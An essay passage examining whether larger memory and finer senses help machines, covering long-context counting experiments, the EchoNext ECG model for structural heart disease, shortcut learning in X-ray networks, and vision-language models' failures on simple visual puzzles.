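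The comparison is uneven because the names came from the dataset's own labels and the tally supplied the count, so the model only had to compare a number with a threshold. The experiment shows that a model can use a good count, but it doesn't show whether the model could have kept one while reading ordinary prose. Exact counting also worked in a further test, where the same models wrote short programs to do it and answered all 1,200 questions correctly.

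In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (October 2026) had a model do both the reading and the bookkeeping. The model could read a stretch of the document or start a copy of itself with a smaller task, and no copy could hold more than 8,000 tokens. For example, to count the sections in which more sentences contain a name than don't, the first copy has to determine that each section needs two counts. It passes that instruction down, the last copies read and count, and the others add up the results.

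Models not trained to use these tools used them badly. Some tried to read the whole document at once or handed the entire question to a copy. Claude Opus 4.6 spent $300 on a test of 100 questions and still counted too high. Sandlund therefore trained a small Qwen model on examples of dividing up the work and compared it with GPT-5.4, which received the whole document.

| Length of document (tokens) | Trained small model, 8,000 tokens per copy | GPT-5.4, whole document |
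|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 61% | 72% |
| 40,000 | 54% | 60% |
| 80,000 | 56% | 54% |
| 160,000 | 46% | 56% |
| 320,000 | 47% | 48% |

These are scores on Oolong questions. Sandlund's claim that the small model matches GPT-5.4 on documents longer than 40,000 tokens is roughly right, but there were only 30 questions at each length, so differences of several points mean little. Neither model did well. The small model also trailed GPT-5.4 on RULER, partly because its score on one task, finding the most common words in a text, fell from 100 to 18 per cent as the text grew. Sandlund attributes this to combining results in a way that loses information. For example, if each copy reports only the most common words in its own part, a word that is fairly common everywhere can be left out of the total.

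On these tasks, keeping better track of the information helped more than having a larger memory. GPT-5 found almost none of the pairs with every entry in its context, while programs that processed the text in pieces found most of them. The pieces had to cover the whole text, and the notes had to suit the question.

### People with paper

People have long made up for a small working memory by writing things down. Someone multiplying two seven-digit numbers on paper thinks about only two digits and a carry at a time, and the rest stays on the page. Belcak and colleagues end by pointing to Alan Turing, who based his definition of computation on a person who can take in only a few symbols at a time and has a limited number of states of mind. Given enough paper and time, such a person can compute anything that is computable.

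Bostrom suggested that a larger working memory might let a mind grasp intuitively what people have to calculate. In these experiments, models that saw more at once were usually little or no more accurate than models that worked in steps, and were sometimes much less accurate. This weakens the case that a larger memory leads to better answers, at least where someone can divide the problem into steps.

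This doesn't show that a memory of human size would be enough. Even with one action per context, the models' contexts typically peaked at 7,000 to 9,000 tokens, which is at least 5,000 words and far more than four chunks. Calculation by hand is also slow. A person checking every pair among a thousand records, at one pair a second, would need 139 hours, while a computer could share the work among many copies of a model.

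Intuitive grasp may matter most before the calculation starts, when someone has to decide what to write down. If two drugs are dangerous only in combination, accurate notes on each will not reveal the danger unless somebody thinks to check the pair. A mind that held all the facts at once might notice such a connection without being asked. The long-input tests could hardly show this, because each included a question that indicated what to look for.

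## Detecting heart disease that cardiologists cannot see in an electrocardiogram

Bostrom and Sotala expected machines to gain from better senses as well as larger memories. The best evidence that better senses help comes from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Neural networks can now use an ECG to detect conditions that medical schools teach it cannot show, and doctors can check the results with a heart scan.

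### What the recording contains

Each heartbeat starts with an electrical signal that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records this signal through electrodes on the chest and limbs. A standard ECG lasts ten seconds and has twelve traces, called leads, that show the same heartbeats from different angles. Doctors typically use the test to find abnormal rhythms, blocked coronary arteries and past heart attacks, according to the hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian (2026).

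Structural heart disease is a fault in the heart's valves, walls or chambers, such as a valve that no longer opens fully. An ECG doesn't produce an image of the heart, so to see these faults doctors need an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows the valves and chambers as the heart beats. The scan is more expensive and complex than an ECG, so many people don't have one until their heart has lost much of its function.

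*Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* explains that when a valve narrows or leaks, the extra pressure or volume of blood gradually changes the size of the heart's chambers and the way the electrical signal travels through them. Doctors know some of the resulting signs, such as a delay in the signal on one side of the heart, but they are unreliable because many people with valve disease lack them and some healthy people have them.

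Developers train networks to detect further signs by pairing each ECG with the findings of a scan of the same patient. EchoNext, the best known of these systems, is a convolutional network. It passes small filters along the trace, and each filter responds to a particular shape wherever it occurs. Later filters respond to combinations of these shapes. The network calculates a probability of disease from all the responses. The training software compares this probability with the scan result and adjusts the filters slightly to reduce the error, so developers don't have to specify which shapes matter.

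### EchoNext and the 13 cardiologists

A team led by the cardiologist Pierre Elias developed EchoNext, which Poterucha and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. NewYork-Presbyterian, where Elias works, reported that the team had used more than 1.2 million pairs of ECGs and scans from 230,000 patients, but the hospital's 2026 announcements put the number of pairs at over 700,000. The network receives the ECG traces, five routine measurements from the ECG, and the patient's age and sex. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.85 at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

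The team then compared EchoNext with 13 cardiologists, who made 3,200 ECG readings, half without EchoNext's output and half with it. The cardiologists scored 64 per cent without the output and 69 per cent with it, while EchoNext scored 77 per cent.

The 77 per cent is almost certainly the share of all ECGs that EchoNext judged correctly, although NewYork-Presbyterian describes it as the share of structural heart problems that EchoNext identified. Power's *AI-Enhanced ECG Interpretation for Structural Heart Disease*, a page on a site that lists clinical trials, gives an accuracy of 77.3 per cent on 150 ECGs, a sensitivity (the share of sick people flagged) of 72.6 per cent and a specificity (the share of healthy people not flagged) of 80.7 per cent. All three figures would result if 62 of the 150 patients were ill and EchoNext correctly judged 45 of them and 71 of the other 88.

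In that case, someone who called every patient healthy would have scored 59 per cent. If the cardiologists read the same ECGs, their score of 64 per cent was only five points better. This supports the medical schools' view that doctors can't detect structural disease from an ECG, but it doesn't show that the ECG contains no sign of it. The comparison covers only what the AI and the cardiologists could detect from the recording. In practice, a cardiologist would also listen to the heart and ask about symptoms.

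Cardiologists who saw the network's output scored below the 77 per cent they could have reached by copying it, so they must have overruled the network more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The researchers wrote that this "warrants further exploration" (quoted in AJMC, 2025). It is at least a reason not to assume that doctors given a more accurate instrument will match its accuracy.

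The team also ran EchoNext for eight months on nearly 85,000 patients who were having an ECG and had never had an echocardiogram. Their doctors didn't know about the run, so it could not affect whom they sent for a scan. EchoNext rated 9 per cent of the patients as high-risk. Within a year, 55 per cent of that group had their first scan. Nearly three-quarters of those scanned had structural disease, twice the usual rate for first scans.

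Doctors had ordered these scans for their own reasons, so they already suspected something in many of the patients. The doubled rate indicates that EchoNext's score added information to that suspicion. It is weaker evidence about the high-risk patients who had no scan. NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that scanning them too might have found about 2,000 more cases if disease were as common among them as among the scanned patients, but it was probably less common because their doctors had seen less reason for a scan.

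### How many flagged patients are ill

A doctor who receives an alert needs to know how likely the patient is to be ill. This is the test's positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the disease is among the people tested (its prevalence) as well as on sensitivity and specificity:

predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

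The top line is the share of all patients who are ill and flagged. The bottom line adds those who are healthy and flagged.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared EchoNext in June 2026. The clearance document (FDA, 2026) includes the manufacturer's results for 102,219 patients in four health systems. Of these patients, 34.8 per cent had structural heart disease. EchoNext's sensitivity was 73.7 per cent and its specificity was 75.2 per cent. The table applies this sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 similar patients and to 1,000 patients among whom the disease is much rarer.

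| | Prevalence of 34.8% | Prevalence of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with structural disease | 348 | 50 |
| Flagged, with disease | 256 | 37 |
| Flagged, without disease | 162 | 236 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 61% | 14% |

In the second group, six out of seven alerts are false alarms, even though the network is just as good at its task. The figures in the first column come from patients who all had an ECG and a scan within 30 days of each other, so a doctor had already seen a reason to scan them. A programme that tested everyone who came in for an ECG would usually find a lower prevalence.

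*Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart* points out that developers can raise the predictive value by looking for several diseases at once, because more patients have at least one of them. According to the FDA's figures, when EchoNext reports any structural disease, it is right 61.6 per cent of the time. Only 4.5 per cent of the patients had aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one heart valve, and when EchoNext reports that disease, it is right 11.8 per cent of the time.

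They can also set a stricter cut-off, which reduces false alarms but misses more disease. In the FDA's data, EchoNext flagged about 42 per cent of patients, against 9 per cent in the silent run. A stricter cut-off is probably one reason so many scans in the silent run found disease. Even with the looser cut-off, EchoNext missed 45 per cent of patients with moderate or severe aortic stenosis, and about 15 per cent of the patients it did not flag had some structural disease. The clearance does not allow doctors to use a negative result to rule out further tests.

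The network's scores can mislead doctors who take them for probabilities. Otabor and colleagues tested EchoNext-Mini, a public model with the same design, on 45,878 patients at a different hospital. Its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.82 on data from the hospital where it was developed, so it ranked patients nearly as well. But its average estimate of the risk of aortic stenosis was 40 per cent, although only 5 per cent of patients had it. It also overestimated the risk of every other individual condition at both hospitals. A simple correction for how common each disease had been in the training data removed most of the error.

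### Whether detection improves care

Finding more disease helps patients only if doctors act on the finding and the treatment works. Randomised trials have mostly tested this with networks that detect a low ejection fraction. The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out, and these trials counted 50 per cent or less as low.

Yao and colleagues published the largest trial, EAGLE, in 2021. It covered 22,641 adults in the United States with no known heart failure. The researchers randomly assigned 120 care teams, rather than individual patients, to work with or without the network. When the network flagged a patient, the team's clinician received an email suggesting an echocardiogram, then reminders if they neither ordered one nor explained why not, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for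 Low Ejection Fraction*. Within 90 days, 2.1 per cent of patients in the alert group had a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction, compared with 1.6 per cent in the other group.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* shows that the extra diagnoses came from scanning more patients. The network flagged about 6 per cent of patients in each group. Doctors who received alerts scanned 49.6 per cent of the flagged patients, and doctors who did not scanned 38.1 per cent. The scans found an ejection fraction of 40 per cent or less at almost the same rate in both groups, 22.1 per cent with alerts and 22.7 per cent without. The additional patients were apparently about as likely to be ill as those whom doctors would have scanned anyway, which suggests that doctors had not already been choosing the sickest of the flagged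 patients. This comparison rests on only about 130 diagnoses.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial of 13,631 patients in a Taiwanese hospital whose doctors were not cardiologists. Within 30 days, 1.5 per cent of patients whose doctors received on-screen alerts were newly diagnosed with low ejection fraction, against 1.1 per cent of the others. Doctors ordered about as many scans in both groups, but among flagged patients, 34.2 per cent of scans found a low ejection fraction when doctors had seen the alert, compared with 20.2 per cent when they had not. Doctors who saw the alerts also consulted cardiologists about flagged patients more often, which may have helped them choose whom to scan.

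Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, at 4.3 per cent with alerts and 4.5 per cent without. This is weak evidence about whether early diagnosis saves lives, because the alerts led to a diagnosis for only an extra 0.4 per cent of patients. Even if every one of those diagnoses had prevented a death, deaths would have fallen by only about 0.4 percentage points. Treatment for a weak heart also takes longer than a month to have its full effect.

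*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined these two trials with one of pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. AI screening increased new diagnoses by 36 per cent, or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as high in its text but low in its table. The lower rating is easier to defend because clinicians knew which patients had an AI result, and because everyone in the AI group of the Nigerian trial had a scan, which would have found more disease even without the AI.

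One trial, by Lin and colleagues (2024), did find fewer deaths when doctors received a warning about patients whom a network predicted to be at high risk of dying. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports results for 15,965 patients under 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The difference was mainly among high-risk patients, whose death rate was 31 per cent lower with warnings (95 per cent confidence interval 10 to 47 per cent).

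That is the best evidence so far that reading an ECG by machine can help patients. It is not evidence about EchoNext, because the warning was about the risk of death and did not identify a disease. The warning may have worked by leading doctors to watch the right patients more closely. Other hospitals would need to repeat the result before anyone relied on the size of the effect.

Regulators have cleared AI tools for reading ECGs, and insurers pay for them, without waiting for such trials. The FDA cleared EchoNext as "substantially equivalent" to an older ECG device, a standard that does not require proof that patients live longer. In August 2026, the agency also cleared a network from Tempus for detecting high pressure in the lung arteries (Hodson, 2026, *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*). Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older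 people, pays hospitals about $136 for an AI assessment of an ECG, according to Hodson's *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG*.

EchoNext is now in trials, including SAGE, which uses it in emergency departments. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* describes a 45-year-old man in that trial whom doctors had treated for asthma and sent home. EchoNext flagged his ECG, a scan found advanced disease of the heart muscle, and he had a heart transplant six months after the diagnosis. EchoNext may well have saved his life, but a single case can't show how often that happens or how many healthy people it sends for unnecessary scans. Elias has founded a company to sell EchoNext, and the hospital has invested in the company, so the trial's results will be better evidence than either's account.

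### Finer sensing or better feedback

In Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025), Elias said he had read more than 10,000 ECGs and could not see what EchoNext detects. One explanation is that the network detects finer detail in the trace. It receives a list of voltages and can respond to differences smaller than the thickness of a printed line. If this explains its advantage, EchoNext is a clear example of what Bostrom and Sotala had in mind.

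The other explanation is that cardiologists get too little feedback. They rarely make a guess about the valves from an ECG and then find out from a scan whether it was right. Many patients never have the scan, and a doctor who believes that an ECG can't show structural disease has no reason to guess. In the network's training data, every ECG was paired with the answer. A person who studied one pair a minute, for eight hours every working day, would need about eight years to get through a million of them. If this explanation is right, the signs may be visible on the page, and cardiologists have never had the chance to learn them.

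The timing detail that EchoNext-Mini receives is little finer than what a sharp-eyed reader can see on paper, which is some evidence against finer sensing as the explanation for the network's performance. Otabor and colleagues reduced each recording from 500 measurements a second to the 250 that the network accepts. An ECG printed at the standard speed uses 25 millimetres of paper for each second, so this comes to ten measurements per millimetre, and a tenth of a millimetre is close to the smallest detail that the eye can make out at reading distance. The voltages, however, are recorded more finely than anyone could read them from paper.

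Other researchers have given networks less information. *Ensemble Deep Learning Algorithm for Structural Heart Disease Screening Using Electrocardiographic Images* (2025) describes networks that look for structural disease in images of ECGs, the same kind that doctors read. Sciencenews.dk's *AI may reveal hidden heart disease through a simple wrist-style ECG* describes a Yale team that trained a network on 194,551 pairs of ECGs and scan reports to test whether even a simple trace, like one from a watch, contains signs of structural disease. If networks do nearly as well with images or a single lead as with full recordings from twelve leads, fine detail can't be the main source of their advantage.

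Researchers could test directly whether finer sensing explains the network's advantage. They could blur each ECG until only the detail a cardiologist can see remained, train a new network on the blurred ECGs from the same patients, and measure how far its accuracy fell. A large fall would support that explanation. They could also train a network on the full recordings, but with cardiologists' opinions of each ECG in place of the scan results. If that network did no better than the cardiologists, fine detail without feedback from the scans would not be enough to outperform them.

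The same test is possible with people. One group of cardiologists would read several thousand ECGs, guess whether each patient had structural disease, and see the scan result straight after each guess. A second group would read the same ECGs without seeing the results. Both would then read ECGs from new patients. If the first group came close to 77 per cent, the network's advantage over today's cardiologists would come mostly from training.

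If the first group did not improve, the reason could be finer sensing, but it could also be that cardiologists cannot combine the signs they see. The signs of disease may be many small changes spread across twelve leads, each visible but of little use alone. A cardiologist may be no more able to combine twenty faint signs than Halford's academics were to relate five variables. To check this, researchers could have the cardiologists mark each sign separately and let a computer add up the marks. If the total predicted disease much better than the cardiologists' overall verdicts, it would mean that the cardiologists could see the signs but not combine them.

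## X-ray models that detect race and other irrelevant facts

EchoNext's sensitivity was useful because the signs it detected were correlated with heart disease. Networks trained on X-rays can also detect facts unrelated to the illness, such as which hospital took the image. A network that bases its diagnoses on such facts can do worse than one that never detected them.

### Race in medical images

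Radiologists generally assume that an X-ray shows nothing about a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to identify it, using three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients and smaller sets of other images. They took patients' self-reported race as the right answer, and they treat race as a social category, not a biological one.

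| Images | AUC on new patients from the same collection | AUC on other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.92 | |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | |

The chest X-ray figures measure how well the models identified Black patients, and the other rows measure how well they distinguished Black patients from White ones. The paper's main text reports no test of radiologists on the same task, so their inability to do it is a plausible assumption.

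The researchers tested whether the networks were relying on average differences between racial groups in body weight, breast density and disease. A model given only a patient's body-mass index had an AUC of at most 0.55. Breast density and age together gave 0.61, and a list of the patient's diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build combined reached only 0.65. The networks also recognised race about as well in patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Bone is the brightest part of an X-ray, and when the researchers clipped the brightest areas, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95.

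However, when the researchers trained a network on data in which diseases were equally common in every group, the AUC fell to 0.75. The main text does not discuss this drop. Part of the signal may have come from differences in disease after all, or balancing the data may have left the network with fewer images to learn from.

The networks could still predict race from degraded images. At a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels the AUC was above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. In most cases the networks did as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. Performance also held up when the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and kept only the fine texture, although the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

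Some of the signal therefore lies in texture that people can't interpret, but some of it remains in 16 grey squares that anyone can see. Radiologists may have missed that part because nobody trained them to look for it, which could also explain why cardiologists miss what EchoNext finds.

Networks predict race better from some kinds of image than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks trained on heart ultrasound predicted age and sex accurately, but predicted race less well, and even less well at other institutions. They seemed to infer race from other traits that differ between the groups. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

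### Knee X-rays, beans and beer

In 2024 Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues had networks predict from knee X-rays whether patients abstained from refried beans or from beer, which should be impossible (Dartmouth Health, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*). They used over 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. These scores are modest, but too high to be luck with so many images.

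The X-rays came from several clinical centres, and the networks could probably tell the centres apart. In a separate paper on the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network that identified the centre correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. They also found that patients' demographics and outcomes differed between centres. If people near one centre eat more refried beans, a network that recognises the centre's equipment can use it to help predict who eats them. The beer result may partly reflect sex, since men drink more beer on average and have larger knees.

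The researchers tried to remove these clues, for example by taking out differences between sites and makers of X-ray machines. The networks then found other patterns, and Dartmouth Health calls the attempts only marginally successful. A network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. But the researchers, quoted in Health Imaging, caution that a network that can learn to recognise such things doesn't necessarily use them when it is trained for another task.

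### How a network learns a shortcut

An invented example shows how a network comes to use an irrelevant clue. A developer collects 1,000 chest X-rays, half from hospital A and half from hospital B. Hospital A specialises in a lung disease, so 450 of its 500 patients have it, compared with 50 of the 500 at hospital B. Both hospitals mark the patient's left side with a letter L on each image, but in different typefaces. The disease causes a faint shadow on the lungs, and judging by the shadow gives the right answer for 80 per cent of patients, whether ill or healthy.

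Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors. The network is right 900 times out of 1,000 if it calls a patient ill whenever the letter is in hospital A's typeface, but only 800 times if it goes by the shadow. The letter is also easier to learn, because it has the same shape in the same place every time. Once the network relies on the letter, it makes few errors, so further training does little to teach it to use the shadow.

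Even a network that had learned both signs would do best on these images by following the letter whenever the two conflict. Of the 130 patients at hospital A who have no shadow, 90 are ill, so "ill" is still the better guess.

The developer tests the network on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, and it is again right 90 per cent of the time. Then hospital C buys the network. There, 300 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, and the letters happen to be in hospital B's typeface.

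| | Network that uses the letter | Network that uses the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at hospitals A and B | 900 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Correct at hospital C | 700 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Ill patients found at hospital C | 0 of 300 | 240 of 300 |

At hospital C, the first network classifies every patient as healthy. A cruder network that couldn't see the letter would have had to learn to detect the shadow, and it would have found 240 of the 300 ill patients.

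Radiologists can see the letter too, but they know it has nothing to do with disease. Like Sotala's proposed sense for computer code, a network picks out what stays constant, but only within its training data. As long as those data come from only two hospitals, the typeface is one of the things that stay constant.

Real shortcuts are sometimes more closely related to the disease. *SHORTKIT-ML* mentions networks that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Drains treat the condition, so these networks would do well on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed but might miss those who still needed treatment. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, describes models that appeared to predict hip fractures, but whose performance collapsed when researchers balanced the data for facts about the patients and their care.

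### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken X-rays of ill patients from one source and X-rays of healthy patients from another, an extreme form of the invented example. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on data collected in the same way to see what the networks learned. They took 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from an online collection, mostly cut from figures in scientific papers, and over 112,000 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital.

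The networks did very well on new images from these sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first collection produced a similar drop, although in Spain the ill and healthy patients came from the same region. Simpler networks did no better, and counting patients as ill only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in the image did not help either.

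To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays. They swapped the letters marking left and right between an ill patient's image and a healthy patient's. This raised the network's estimated odds that the healthy patient had COVID-19 about a million-fold and lowered the ill patient's odds by a factor of almost 300. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the estimated odds of COVID-19 about 700-fold.

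DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to redraw healthy patients' X-rays to look like those of COVID-19 patients. It changed the letters and the edges of the image, but it also clouded the lungs, as the disease does. Networks can therefore learn genuine signs of COVID-19, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these signs accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

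Testing a network at another hospital, the usual safeguard, doesn't detect every shortcut. If more men than women get a disease at both hospitals, a network can score well at both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained at one hospital could still recognise a patient's sex at another, as well as the direction in which the X-ray beam had passed through the chest. EchoNext's public version did fairly well on this kind of test, so it is unlikely to depend heavily on one hospital's equipment, but it could still use shortcuts that work across hospitals.

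### Who bears the errors

A shortcut based on race, age or sex can also make a network miss more disease in some groups than in others. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) investigated this with 3,456 networks trained on one large American collection of chest X-rays. The networks were trained to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or the absence of disease.

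After training each network, the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier to predict patients' race, sex or age from the network's internal activations. The classifier's AUC measured how strongly the network encoded each trait. The researchers then compared how often the network missed disease in different groups, such as Black and White patients, or people aged 18 to 40 and people over 80. These rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups.

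Networks that encoded a trait more strongly also had more unequal errors. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was recognising healthy patients, 0.71 for race when it was detecting fluid, and 0.59 for sex when it was detecting a collapsed lung. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, these correlations don't prove that the networks used the traits. A network can contain information that has no effect on its answer, as Gong found in language models.

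Better evidence comes from changing how the networks learn. In one method, a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal values, and training penalises the first network whenever the prediction is correct, which discourages it from encoding the trait. Corrections of this kind removed nearly all of a 20-point gap between young and old patients in some networks' detection of an enlarged heart, while overall AUC stayed about the same. In some tasks, however, the fairer networks' probabilities became less accurate for some groups than for others.

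The improvement often disappeared at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues checked 16 combinations of disease and trait to see whether the networks that were fairest at their original hospital were also the fairest on X-rays from other hospitals. In five combinations, networks that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair at the others, and in three more the relationship was weak. One network, trained to recognise healthy patients, had almost no gap between men and women at its original hospital. At another hospital, the share of ill patients it wrongly called healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

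Across 42 combinations of outside collection, disease and trait, networks chosen because they encoded the least about patients' traits were fairer on average than those chosen for the smallest fairness gap on their original data. This supports the view that the shortcuts caused some of the inequality. Developers can also use this method in practice, because they can measure what a network encodes without any data from the hospital that will use it.

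### Useful signals and harmful ones

Some of these traits should inform a diagnosis. Breast cancer is far more common in women, and EchoNext's developers deliberately supply the patient's age and sex. Yang and colleagues argue that where a trait causes disease, a network should weight it according to its real effect. This is harder with race, which may affect disease indirectly, for example through poverty. The strength of that link varies between places and over time, so a network that has learned it in one city may be wrong about patients in another.

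Even an accurate signal may not help the doctor. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine. A network that recognises the machine will correctly rate those patients as high-risk, but the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knew how ill they were.

Developers have become better at finding shortcuts, using three kinds of methods. Heat maps show which parts of an image most affect the answer, shortcut tests check for a particular suspected clue, and edited images, such as those made with the chest X-ray tool *RoentMod*, show whether changing one feature changes the diagnosis. Some developers also check the data before training begins. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that does this for large collections, and warns that adding more data doesn't necessarily help.

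*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each respond to one kind of clue. If a detector that responds only to sharpness can distinguish COVID-19 patients from others, sharpness is a shortcut in that collection. The detectors showed that sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but that neither was a shortcut in three collections that medical professionals assembled. Careful collection evidently helps, but one of those three, BIMCV, also supplied the X-rays of Spanish COVID-19 patients in DeGrave and colleagues' experiment, where networks learned shortcuts once those images were combined with healthy patients' X-rays from another source.

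Removing shortcuts is harder than finding them. A developer can crop out a letter or balance the number of ill patients from each hospital, but the networks trained on knee X-rays then used other clues instead. Race is even harder to remove, because Gichoya and colleagues could not trace it to any one part or feature of the image. Yang and colleagues got their fairest results at new hospitals by penalising networks for encoding a trait, but the fairness gaps were still larger on average than those of the best network available for each hospital. This method also works only for traits that someone has recorded.

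The problem may spread as developers build more diagnostic tools on large, general-purpose image models. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in such models, warns that a shortcut in one model can pass into every tool built on it. A hospital that buys several of these tools might then find that they agree because they all make the same mistake.

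## General AI models on simple visual puzzles

The networks that read ECGs and X-rays each do one job. General models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, which researchers call vision-language models, can answer questions about text, photographs, diagrams and in some cases video. They come closer to the many-sensed minds that Bostrom and Sotala imagined, but a model can accept many kinds of input and still interpret images poorly.

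Ordinary tests can hide a model's poor visual perception because its broad knowledge can make up for it. MMMU, a popular test, has 11,500 college-level questions that come with pictures. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models could score 42.9 per cent on MMMU without the pictures. Some researchers have therefore turned to puzzles that require almost no knowledge.

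### Line crossings and circled letters

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models of the time on seven kinds of computer-generated puzzle made from simple shapes and letters. In one, two coloured lines, each with a single bend, run across the image, and the model has to say whether they cross zero, one or two times. In another, a red oval surrounds one letter of a word such as "Acknowledgement", and the model has to name the letter.

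The researchers expected people to get every answer right. The four models averaged 58 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for guessing. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78 per cent overall and 75 per cent on the line crossings.

GPT-4o did very well on opticians' eye charts, where each symbol stands alone, so "blind" is too strong a word. Larger images made little difference on most of the puzzles. The models had trouble when shapes overlapped, touched or stood close together. When asked which letter in a word was circled, they often named the one next to it, even though they could spell out the whole word. Most did better with spaces between the letters.

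The models also relied on familiar patterns. All four usually counted five overlapping rings correctly, but three were nearly always wrong with six or more. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a larger group, it answered "five" 99.7 per cent of the time, probably because the Olympic logo has five overlapping rings.

### Puzzles for children

These models are now out of date, and BabyVision ran a similar test on newer ones. Chen and colleagues consulted textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development, picked about 100 example pictures, and searched the internet for similar ones. This gave them 388 questions of 22 types, and two experts had to agree on every answer. In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the solver must match each item to its bin. In others, the solver counts the blocks in a stack or finds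 the identical figures in a crowded picture.

Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test. The models ran at their highest reasoning setting, and their scores are averages of three attempts.

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace a line | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% |
| Find the way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 8.3% |
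| Count blocks in a stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Find identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 19.1% |
| All 22 types | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |

Each type has only about 18 questions on average, so the overall scores are more reliable than the scores for individual types. Even so, the models were clearly better at patterns that follow a rule than at tracing a line.

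Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat the three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. That is a difference of four answers on a 20-question test, and the children all came from one school population, so the comparison with particular ages is rough. Chen and colleagues exaggerate when they write that three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly", since Gemini made many mistakes and still outscored them. The gap between the models and adults is much better established.

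### What gets lost between the picture and the answer

In a typical vision-language model, an encoder divides the picture into small squares and turns them into lists of numbers. A language model then receives these lists together with the tokens of the question. In this design, the encoder processes the picture without using the question. A person asked whether two circles touch will look at the gap between them, but the encoder cannot focus on the gap in response to the question.

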